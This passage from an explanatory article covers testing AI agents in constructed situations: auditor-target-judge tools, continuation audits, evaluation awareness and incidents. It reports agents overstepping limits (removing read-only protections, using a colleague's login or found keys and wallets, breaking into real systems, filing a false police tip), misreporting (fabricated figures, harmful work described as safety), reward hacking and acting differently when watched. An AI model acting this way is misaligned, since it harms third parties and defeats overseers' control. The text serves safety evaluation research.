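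The study's reported bounds come from a shortened version of this formula, which gives exactly zero when there is one parameter and no violations. No finite number of runs without violations can justify a bound of zero, so the reported bounds may be too low.

Prashant and Easwaran also use the two barriers to choose where to train next. States between the barriers are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, so the program finds starting states that lead to them and continues training from those starting states. The table shows the lower and upper bounds for a four-legged robot called Ant and for CartPole. Curriculum adversarial training, the closest competitor in the study, exposes the agent to increasingly difficult disturbances.

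| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| More ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |
| Training from states between the barriers | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

Training from the uncertain states narrowed the gap between the bounds far more than ordinary training did. Yet the upper bound was 18%, so the robot could still violate its constraint in up to 18% of runs. More runs would give a low upper bound only if the policy rarely failed, because a valid upper bound cannot be below the true failure rate.

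The guarantee also assumes that every starting state is safe, that the cautious region lies inside the generous one, and that the sampled runs are representative of the runs in service. The researchers describe the last assumption as trivial. Under that assumption, a certificate for the braking car based on runs at up to 15 m/s would not cover the faster road.

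## How are language-model agents tested from constructed situations?

Most of the methods so far describe a state as a list of numbers, such as the two for the braking car or the 66 for the driving agent in CARLA. A language-model agent's state is instead the transcript so far plus its files and tools, and a tester has no natural way to divide transcripts into cells or measure the distance between them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Testers also can't easily tell what counts as a small change. Adding 1 m/s to the braking car's speed lengthens its stopping distance by a few metres, but rewording a request can make a rare harmful answer common, as Angell and colleagues found.

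A language model works from its transcript, so a tester can set its memory by writing the transcript. This avoids the blank or impossible memory values that cause trouble with recurrent networks. The environment is harder to set up because, whenever the agent opens a file or runs a command, the tester has to supply a result that fits everything earlier in the transcript.

Language-model agents also have safety constraints that are harder to check than a collision in a simulator. No simple program can check "do nothing beyond what the user asked for", so testers write such constraints in words and often use another language model as the test oracle.

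### The auditor, the target and the judge

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, divides the work of a test among three models. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe how an audit runs:

1. The tester gives the auditor model a seed instruction, which is a short description of the kind of test to carry out.
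2. The auditor invents a scenario to match and sends a message to the target, the model under test.
3. When the target uses a tool, for example to open a file, the auditor makes up the result.
4. The auditor reads the target's response and decides what to do next. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several scales, such as how concerning the target's behaviour was.

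The auditor creates the states and directs the search. It uses each response to choose the next step, as a fuzzing loop does, and it rolls back much as the Super Mario tests backtrack. But it relies on its own judgement rather than a numerical score, so a tester can't easily tell which situations it has neglected.

AI developers use Petri to test models before release and publish the findings in system cards, their reports on new models. The tool's second version, released in 2026, came with 181 seed instructions.

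Petri's main weakness is that the auditor has to invent a whole workplace, and the result often looks artificial. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger at Anthropic had models compare Petri transcripts with transcripts of real use, the models rated the Petri transcript as less realistic 95% of the time. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar tried to reduce this problem with Gram, a framework that instructs the auditor to observe the target instead of trying to provoke it.

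### Continuing a real session

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start from a real session instead. They take the record of a person working with a coding agent, cut it partway through, and let an auditor continue it towards a situation of their choice. The method, called Continuation Audits, tests for overeagerness, which means taking surprising and sometimes reckless actions, beyond what a reasonable user would expect, to achieve the user's goals.

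A language model reads each session together with the seed instruction and picks the most natural place to cut. Everything before the cut is the prefix. After the cut, the auditor writes the user's messages and the tool results, and the target writes the agent's side, for at most three exchanges. The judge reads the whole transcript but counts only the target's actions after the cut, not the earlier agent's. A real user and agent produced the prefix, so most of the constructed state is certain to be reachable.

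The sessions came from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851. Lim and Neo kept those in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written all the code, the user wrote in English, and nobody had labelled any misbehaviour. From the remaining 716 they chose 100 sessions, with at most four from any one project, since a purely random draw would have taken about 30 from a single codebase. They then tested three models in three situations:

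- **Only questions.** The user asks how or why something works and never requests a change.
- **Colleague's login.** The agent's own login fails, and a named colleague's working login is in a nearby file.
- **Read-only file.** The task requires a change to one file, and the system refuses because the file is read-only.

With 100 sessions for each combination, this made 900 audits. The auditor and all the judges were DeepSeek V4 Flash.

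To measure realism, Lim and Neo gave a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a set of 30 real sessions, and asked which was more realistic. An audit's realism win rate is the share of its pairs in which the judge chose the audit. Ten of the 30 real sessions contained misbehaviour, so that the judge couldn't identify the audits by misbehaviour alone. Lim and Neo evaluated 90 audits this way, which continued ten of the sessions.

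| Transcript | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| The real sessions that the audits continued | 0.43 |
| Continuation audits | 0.42 |
| Petri audits with no prefix, using Gram's instructions | 0.29 |

The real sessions scored 0.43 instead of 0.5, presumably because these ten happened to look a little less typical than the 30 in the comparison set. The useful figure is therefore the gap between the audits and their own source sessions, which was 0.012, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

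This result is weaker than it looks. About 92% of the variation in the audits' scores came from differences between the ten sessions, which suggests that the judge relied heavily on the prefix, and the prefix is real in every case. The test is weaker evidence of whether the few exchanges the auditor wrote would look real on their own. A more capable target might also detect things that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly small model, missed.

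A second check was for signs that the targets suspected a test. In 5 of the 900 audits, the target seemed unsure whether it was in a test, but no target ever said outright that it was. The same check flagged 1 of the 100 real sessions. In one of the five audits, Kimi K3 remarked that an identifier in a tool result looked fake, and the auditor had made it up.

### What the three models did

The situation affected the violation rate far more than the choice of model did.

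| Situation | What counts as a violation | Share of audits with a violation | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's login | using it | 1–6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Only questions | changing files | 6–31% | Kimi K3 |
| Read-only file | getting round the protection | 87–94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |

Lim and Neo conclude that each model has its own characteristic weakness. With 100 audits per model in each situation, though, differences such as 6 violations versus 1, or 94 versus 87, could easily be due to chance. The evidence is good only for Kimi K3, which changed files in 31% of question-only audits, compared with 15% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

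Most of the behaviour was also mild. A separate judge used a scale of 1 to 10 to score how far each target went beyond its instructions and how serious the consequences were. About seven in ten audits scored 1, and the three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5. Even with the read-only file, where nearly every audit contained a violation, they averaged only about 1.8.

None of these percentages is a failure rate in service, and neither was the failure rate from hard starts in the importance-sampling example. To estimate the rate in service, a tester would also need to know how often coding agents encounter a read-only file or a colleague's login, which the study doesn't estimate.

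The 87–94% figure also had a possible innocent explanation, since an agent could reasonably take a read-only error for a broken setting that needs repair. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the same 100 audits with an added project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, so by the 3/n rule, each model's true rate in this situation is probably below 3%. Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it described the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for ways to work around it. In another, it removed the protection by reflex, reread the rule, and did not edit the file.

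Rerunning the same situations with two other models works like a differential test. Both models respected the rule, so Kimi K3's failures were avoidable. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, had reported that the model could be excessively proactive.

The low rate for the colleague's login is harder to interpret because in several audits the target took no step that would have revealed the login, and the auditor, which was instructed to observe, didn't push it to take one. Unlike *EAST*, the study doesn't check that the agent encountered the hazard. If the login came up in only half of the audits, the rate among those would be 2–12% instead of 1–6%.

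The prefixes also came from Claude Code, but none of the three targets is a Claude model, so a target might detect that another model had written "its" earlier turns and behave differently. The scan for suspicion wouldn't have caught this, because it checked only for signs that the target suspected a test. One of the targets, DeepSeek V4 Pro, belongs to the same family as the auditor and judge, which could have raised or lowered its scores relative to the others.

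### Can a model judge the result?

To check the judges, a person labelled 30 of Lim and Neo's audits, ten for each situation, without seeing the verdicts. For the colleague's login and the read-only file, the person agreed with the judge in every case the person could decide. For the question-only audits, they agreed in 7 of 10. In the other three, the target had changed only comments or documentation, which the person didn't count as a violation. The written rule covers any change to a file, so Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts.

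Both readings of the constraint are reasonable, but the choice between them greatly affects the results. When weighted to represent all the question-only audits, the person's labels confirmed only about 55% of the violations that the judge reported. Ten audits are too few to estimate that figure precisely, but Kimi K3's 31% could be much lower under the looser reading. A constraint such as "never collide" leaves little room for this kind of ambiguity.

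How the tester uses the judge also matters. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 65 transcripts and found that a judge scoring one scale at a time matched people better than one scoring every scale at once. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had to replace their first judge because it often refused to score the transcripts. They averaged the scores of three other models instead. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

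A target's own wording can also mislead the judge. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) tested whether command-line agents, which run commands on a computer, would help a user commit crimes. The judge recorded two transcripts as refusals, but when the researchers read them, they found that the target had done the harmful work and described it as a safety measure.

As with the monitors trained on crashes, even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when violations are rare. If an agent breaks the constraint in 1 audit in 1,000, a person has to read about ten false alarms for every real violation. Reducing false alarms can make a judge miss more real cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its monitor for cheating in test transcripts several times to cut false alarms, then checked it against cases people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds on the number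 of real cases.

### When the agent recognises the test

A constructed state is useful only if the agent would behave the same way in the real situation it represents. But a policy responds to everything in the state, including details the tester added by accident. If those details lead a language model to recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently from how it would in use.

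Suppose a model breaks a constraint 11% of the time when it believes the situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real use, the rate there is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 11% = 10%. More tests of the same kind would measure the 3% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 10%.

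A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding every transcript that mentions a test would not remove every case of recognition. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore distinguishes unprompted awareness, which is how often a model brings up the possibility of a test in its reasoning or answers, from prompted awareness, which is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the unprompted measure as a lower bound on awareness and the prompted one as closer to an upper bound. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified tests less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

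More recent models are much more likely to raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of test runs. That figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being tested or acted on that belief. Anthropic's figures for the model come closer. An investigator used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the choices changed,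 or by how much.

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, and an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased.

Agents can also behave less safely in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings they come across during a task, and compared the results with the same models in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test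 runs and in 5% to 24% of real use.

The models' success depended on what they guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 23% of the time, probably because they treated the genuine warning as a planted instruction and ignored it. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in a test, the results did not change significantly, but stating the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

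The study's test situations matched the real ones only approximately, and its six models from one company are a small sample. But together with the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, it shows that evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the results.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested shouldn't excuse a violation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident where a model attacked real people after reasoning, without good grounds, that they were part of a simulation. They recommend counting violations as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A lack of violations is harder to use as evidence when the model suspects a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026),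 one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### Replaying real sessions

The most direct remedy is to use as much real material as possible. LURE, by Ivanov and Africa, replays a real agent session, then adds one request that tests the model's alignment. Ivanov describes the resulting tests as indistinguishable from production data. Continuation Audits also begin with a real session, but the auditor can continue it for several exchanges, which can reveal behaviour that no single request would.

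AI developers have far more sessions to draw on. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses anonymised conversations from a recent OpenAI deployment to put a new model in the same situations before release. This also makes the tests more representative, because each kind of conversation appears roughly as often as it does in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't do the same, since user conversations are private. Public collections such as SWE-Chat are a partial substitute.

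Even a replay is only partly real, because once the new model acts differently from the old one, the recorded tool results no longer apply and new ones must be simulated. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in these results can reveal the simulation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

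### Spending more computation on realism

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's invented scenarios more realistic by having the auditor revise each action before using it. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result, a copy of the target suggests how to make the draft look more like real use, and the auditor rewrites it. Another copy of the target then compares the old and new versions and keeps the more realistic one. In the main version of the method, four drafts each go through two rounds of this process. A knockout tournament then selects one of the four results.

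They also tested a simpler change for coding audits, running the target inside a real agent program such as Claude Code. The target receives the same system prompt, tool definitions and reminders as in ordinary use. The table shows the realism win rates, measured by having a copy of the target choose between an audit and a real transcript.

| Target | All audits: ordinary Petri | All audits: revised drafts | Coding audits: ordinary Petri | Coding audits: real agent program |
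|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In coding audits, both changes together worked better than either alone. But the most capable models still picked out the audit more than nine times in ten, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell it from real use. These figures are also a reason for caution about the 0.29 that Petri audits scored in Lim and Neo's study. That study used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge and different real transcripts, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a weak judge may make audits look more realistic than they would to a stronger target.

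Part of the gain from revising drafts could be an artefact, because copies of the same model guided the revisions and judged the results. The drop in spoken awareness is more independent evidence, because two other models scored it. Spoken awareness fell for all four targets, although GPT-5.5 showed so little to begin with that its change is uncertain.

Revision also pulled audits away from their purpose. A realistic workday seldom contains the situation the tester wants to see, so each revision tends to make the test milder or move it off the subject. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5, whose suggestions kept to the test's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Revision still improved realism when the researchers looked only at audits that had stayed on the subject.

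Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using the same computation for a longer search, giving the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. The worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the revised audits did, but the branches were less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for the revised audits on the same seeds. The researchers recommend the longer search for finding as many failures as possible, and revision when the concern is that models behave differently in tests.

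Greater realism also changed the kinds of failure that the audits found. In ordinary Petri audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The scenarios that triggered it combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to ignore it and nobody else to turn to. The realistic audits didn't produce that combination, and GPT-5.5's score fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it refused blunt harmful requests but went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work. A tester who used only the ordinary audits would have overestimated GPT-5.5's tendency to take drastic action and missed Sonnet 4.6's compliance with harmful routine work.

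### Realistic workspaces

Song and Qi's test, ANCHOR, uses real command-line agent programs. The tasks come from US court records, and an auditor plays a persistent malicious user. In one experiment, the auditor could also prepare the agent's workspace with project instructions, simulated company systems and ordinary office files such as emails and expense reports. One model reduced the criminal scenario to neutral facts about the person's job, and another wrote the files from those facts alone, so that nothing in them hinted at the crime.

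Across 30 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, the realistic workspace raised the combined harm score from 82.1 to 85.9 out of 100. Of the score's two halves, the measure of how much help the agent gave fell from 98.6 to 88.2, while the measure of how much damage its work could do rose from 65.7 to 83.7. The agent's score for going beyond its instructions also rose, from 29.6 to 55.2. It never refused in either condition. Song and Qi did not measure evaluation awareness, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent found the workspace more convincing. The extra detail may just have given it more information to use.

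Kissane and colleagues took a similar approach at Anthropic, giving Petri's auditor a library of real codebases to draw on, and found that this made audits more realistic. Slater's team tried it with a single codebase and saw a smaller effect. In eight of ten comparisons, the judges' realism rating changed by at most 0.6 on a 10-point scale. In the other two, where the starting ratings were lowest, it rose by 1.2 and 1.5. Most ratings were already high, which left little room for improvement.

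### How much depends on the auditor

Giving the auditor a real codebase had a much larger effect on what the audits found. In October 2026, Slater and colleagues reported tests of three behaviours: obeying harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks, giving in to a user who pushes for a bad code change, and reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete an impossible coding task. They used two auditors and two targets, with 20 audits for each combination. The auditor received a real codebase, transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, or neither. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking on a scale from 1 to 10.

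| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Real codebase | Earlier transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 scored from 1.3 to 9.1 as a target, although the model was the same throughout. A tester who saw only the 1.3 score could have concluded that the model rarely cheats.

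The codebase lowered the score wherever there was room for it to fall. Slater and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't separate. The codebase may have tied the auditor to a setting poorly suited to provoking the behaviour, or the target may cheat less when the work looks real. In the first case, the low scores would hide a real weakness, while in the second they would be closer to the target's behaviour in use.

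The score rose in every row when the auditor received the earlier transcripts along with the abstract of the paper that describes the benchmark. Most of the increase remained when the researchers supplied the abstract without the transcripts, so the auditor had mainly learned what reward hacking looks like rather than how the target tends to misbehave. With seed instructions from Kissane and colleagues that describe the behaviour in other words, the transcripts no longer made a difference to the same judges' scores.

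An auditor may also refuse the task. In the audits for harmful instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked it as a possible cybersecurity risk unless it had the codebase, so the team had to exclude its results from the analysis. Song and Qi avoided refusals by training an auditor to play a malicious user. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused that auditor, but it refused in 79% of ordinary Petri audits. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model didn't lower the refusal rate.

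Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before choosing one. Using the same auditor for every model makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't establish which model is safer. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and nothing extra, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave in to user pressure more than Grok 4.5 did (scores of 5.7 and 3.4). When the auditor had the codebase, DeepSeek's score fell to 4.1 and Grok's rose to 5.0.

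## How does this testing fit with benchmarks, red teaming and monitoring?

An audit's score depends heavily on the auditor, so developers need other evidence as well. Benchmarks measure a system's average score on a fixed set of tasks. In red teaming, people or models try to make a system fail. Developers also use formal verification where feasible and monitor the system in use. The table shows what each method might reveal about the braking car, which starts to brake 30 metres from an obstacle whatever its speed.

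| Method | Question | Possible result for the braking car | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How well does the policy do on average on a fixed set of tasks? | No collisions in 1,000 drives at up to 15 m/s | Behaviour outside the set |
| Red teaming | Can a determined searcher cause a failure? | A collision at 20 m/s | How far the problem extends |
| Probing constructed states | Where do the failures lie? | Avoidable collisions begin at about 17.3 m/s | How often the car is in those states |
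| Formal verification | Does any failure exist in a stated set? | Proof that there are none at up to 17.3 m/s, if the car starts with room to stop | States outside the set, and errors in the model |
| Monitoring | What happened in use? | Two collisions in the first month on a faster road | What will happen on other roads |

Red teaming overlaps most with constructed-state testing, because a red team that makes the car crash at 20 m/s has usually constructed a state to do it. But red teams tend to stop once they have an example. To find how far the problem extends, a tester can keep the distance fixed and repeatedly halve the range of speeds between a safe run at 15 m/s and the crash at 20 m/s. Six more runs locate the boundary to within 0.1 m/s.

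For a language model, the equivalent is to change one feature of the situation at a time, as Lim and Neo did when they added a project rule against editing read-only files. Examples are still a useful start. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes constructed cases in which agents alter records, hide a code change or mislabel a transcript, and presents them as reference points for measuring similar failures later.

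### From chosen states to a rate in use

A violation rate on chosen states depends on which states the tester chose. If S is the kind of situation tested, the rate in use is

rate in use = (share of use in S) × (failure rate in S) + (share of use outside S) × (failure rate outside S)

A test on constructed states measures how often a policy fails in those states, not how often it reaches them. Kimi K3 broke the read-only rule in 13 of 100 audits. If 1 session in 1,000 involves a read-only file and such a rule, it would break the rule in about 1.3 sessions in 10,000. If only 1 session in 100,000 does, it would break the rule in about 1.3 sessions in a million. The audits are consistent with both figures, and neither figure includes failures in other situations.

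*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, shows how large the gap between rates in testing and monitoring can be. In tests where the model had to continue from text written in advance, it acted destructively 18–25% of the time. Anthropic's monitoring found that it circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. The choice of states explains only part of this difference, because the two rates cover different behaviours and a monitor can miss cases.

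A tester can connect the two kinds of rate in two ways. If the tester drew the states at random with known probabilities, importance weights can correct for how they were chosen. Otherwise, the tester needs data on how often such states occur. Monitoring can provide this, since searching a million sessions for read-only errors is much easier than judging whether the agent misbehaved in each one. The tested states must also be typical of their kind, because testing a red team's most provocative version of a situation will overstate the failure rate for ordinary versions. Logs from an old model may be a poor guide to how often a new one reaches these states, since a more persistent model will run into more locked files.

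Even a count of real events means little without the right denominator. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one per 47,000. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth and describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one per 120 million, about 2,600 times lower than the first rate.

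Neither figure measures how often such break-ins happen when customers use the models. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a break-in. A better predictor of what happens when a test network is misconfigured would be the rate among runs with a live connection and a real system within reach, which would be higher than either figure.

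The search can also miss cases. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The company noticed these transcripts only while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims.

### The cost of testing on live websites

Live websites make a test realistic but also let it do real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and bypassed restrictions on data or on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

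Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, a delay the police called unacceptable.

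Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in July and suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations in October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and they stopped all of them. This check is necessary but weak, because the tools could still miss other cases. Similarly, a repaired policy needs testing with more than the search that found its crashes.

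Offline copies of websites are safer, and the tester can reset them and repeat a test exactly. But a copy can leave out the detail that causes a failure. In another of Anthropic's cases, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A developer who built a copy of that form might add a confirmation page, since many forms have one, and the failure would not occur in the test.

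Outside testers face the same choice. The UK's AISI gave agents live internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's, but authorised them to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI reports 19 incidents in the evaluation, two of them involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Isolation can also fail, so a test environment needs its own monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

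### Could earlier tests have caught OpenAI's incidents?

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task.

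Many of these failures happened during training or evaluation, so OpenAI's own runs had already put the models in the dangerous situations. In the hospital case, the test oracle failed. An automated grader marked some of the agent's research responses correct but didn't consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. If the oracle checks only whether the agent finished the task, a test can reach a dangerous state, produce a violation and still record a success. OpenAI has since improved its grading and extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation runs, which implies that some had gone unmonitored.

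Testers could also have anticipated several incidents in which an agent couldn't finish its task with the access it had and found a credential that would let it continue. Besides the wallet case, IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that found an exposed access key while looking for a California county's earnings figures. It used the key without permission, still couldn't get the figures, and made them up. Lim and Neo tested a similar situation in their audits with a colleague's login and found violations in 1–6% of cases. A developer might accept a 1% rate in a small test, but it would mean 10,000 violations if training produced a million such situations.

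Outsiders can't judge how good OpenAI's earlier tests were from the published cases without also knowing which situations the company had already tested and what the results were. They can't estimate a failure rate from the cases either, because OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge its assumptions. Choosing cases this way is sensible for building new tests, but it makes the collection unrepresentative.

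### How METR weighed Anthropic's evidence

Developers combine results from constructed situations with other evidence when they argue that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about the risk that its models' misalignment could cause catastrophic harm. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Tests of the models' behaviour are one of four supports for the claim about hidden misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in situations that are hard to find.

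METR reviewed this argument in October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess is that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They call the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

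Showing that a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan has an advantage over any set of probes, because it then doesn't matter which untested situation might lead the model to try. But this argument stops holding as models improve, and it requires tests that can still measure their limits. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated in March that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. A benchmark that has run out of hard tasks can show that a model is capable without showing the limits of its abilities.

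For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a November review of a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

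### Approval tests for automated cars

The most developed official use of constructed situations is in approving automated cars. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The required tests include an obstacle in the lane, a braking car ahead, and another vehicle cutting in. An independent testing body chooses the exact speeds and distances, which makes it harder for manufacturers to prepare for one particular test.

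For a slower vehicle that cuts in and keeps a steady speed, the regulation states when a collision counts as avoidable. The system must avoid hitting the vehicle if the time to collision, as the vehicle enters the lane, is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. Multiplying by v turns this into a distance of v²/12 + 0.35v metres, which is the braking car's stopping-distance formula with stronger brakes (6 m/s² instead of 5) and a reaction delay of 0.35 seconds. At a difference of 10 m/s, the system must prevent the collision if the gap is more than 11.8 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

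The regulation's guidance also describes a competent and careful human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. Comparing the system with this driver is a differential test in which a simple formula replaces the stronger policy.

Besides these tests, the regulation requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and a drive in real traffic before approval, and reports of critical incidents afterwards. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing that a vehicle meets this target from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years of non-stop driving by one car.

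Driving regulators have two advantages over testers of language-model agents. They can use traffic recordings to measure how often and how closely vehicles cut in, so they can connect test results to real use. They also have a fairly simple formula for what a careful driver could have avoided, while nobody has an equivalent formula for an agent that finds a colleague's password.

### Should such tests decide a release?

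The best argument for relying on constructed situations is that they provide evidence before anyone gets hurt. Monitoring can only find a failure after it has happened, and the Philadelphia tip shows that detection can take months even when the developer has the transcripts. Ordinary test runs can't rule out the rare failures that matter for a widely used model. Developers can also repeat a constructed situation on each new version to see whether a known weakness has returned.

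One argument against relying on these tests is that a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose situations the model handles well, or to stop looking once the results are good. Developers can also train models to do well on known tests, and a better score may then reflect familiarity with the test rather than safer behaviour.

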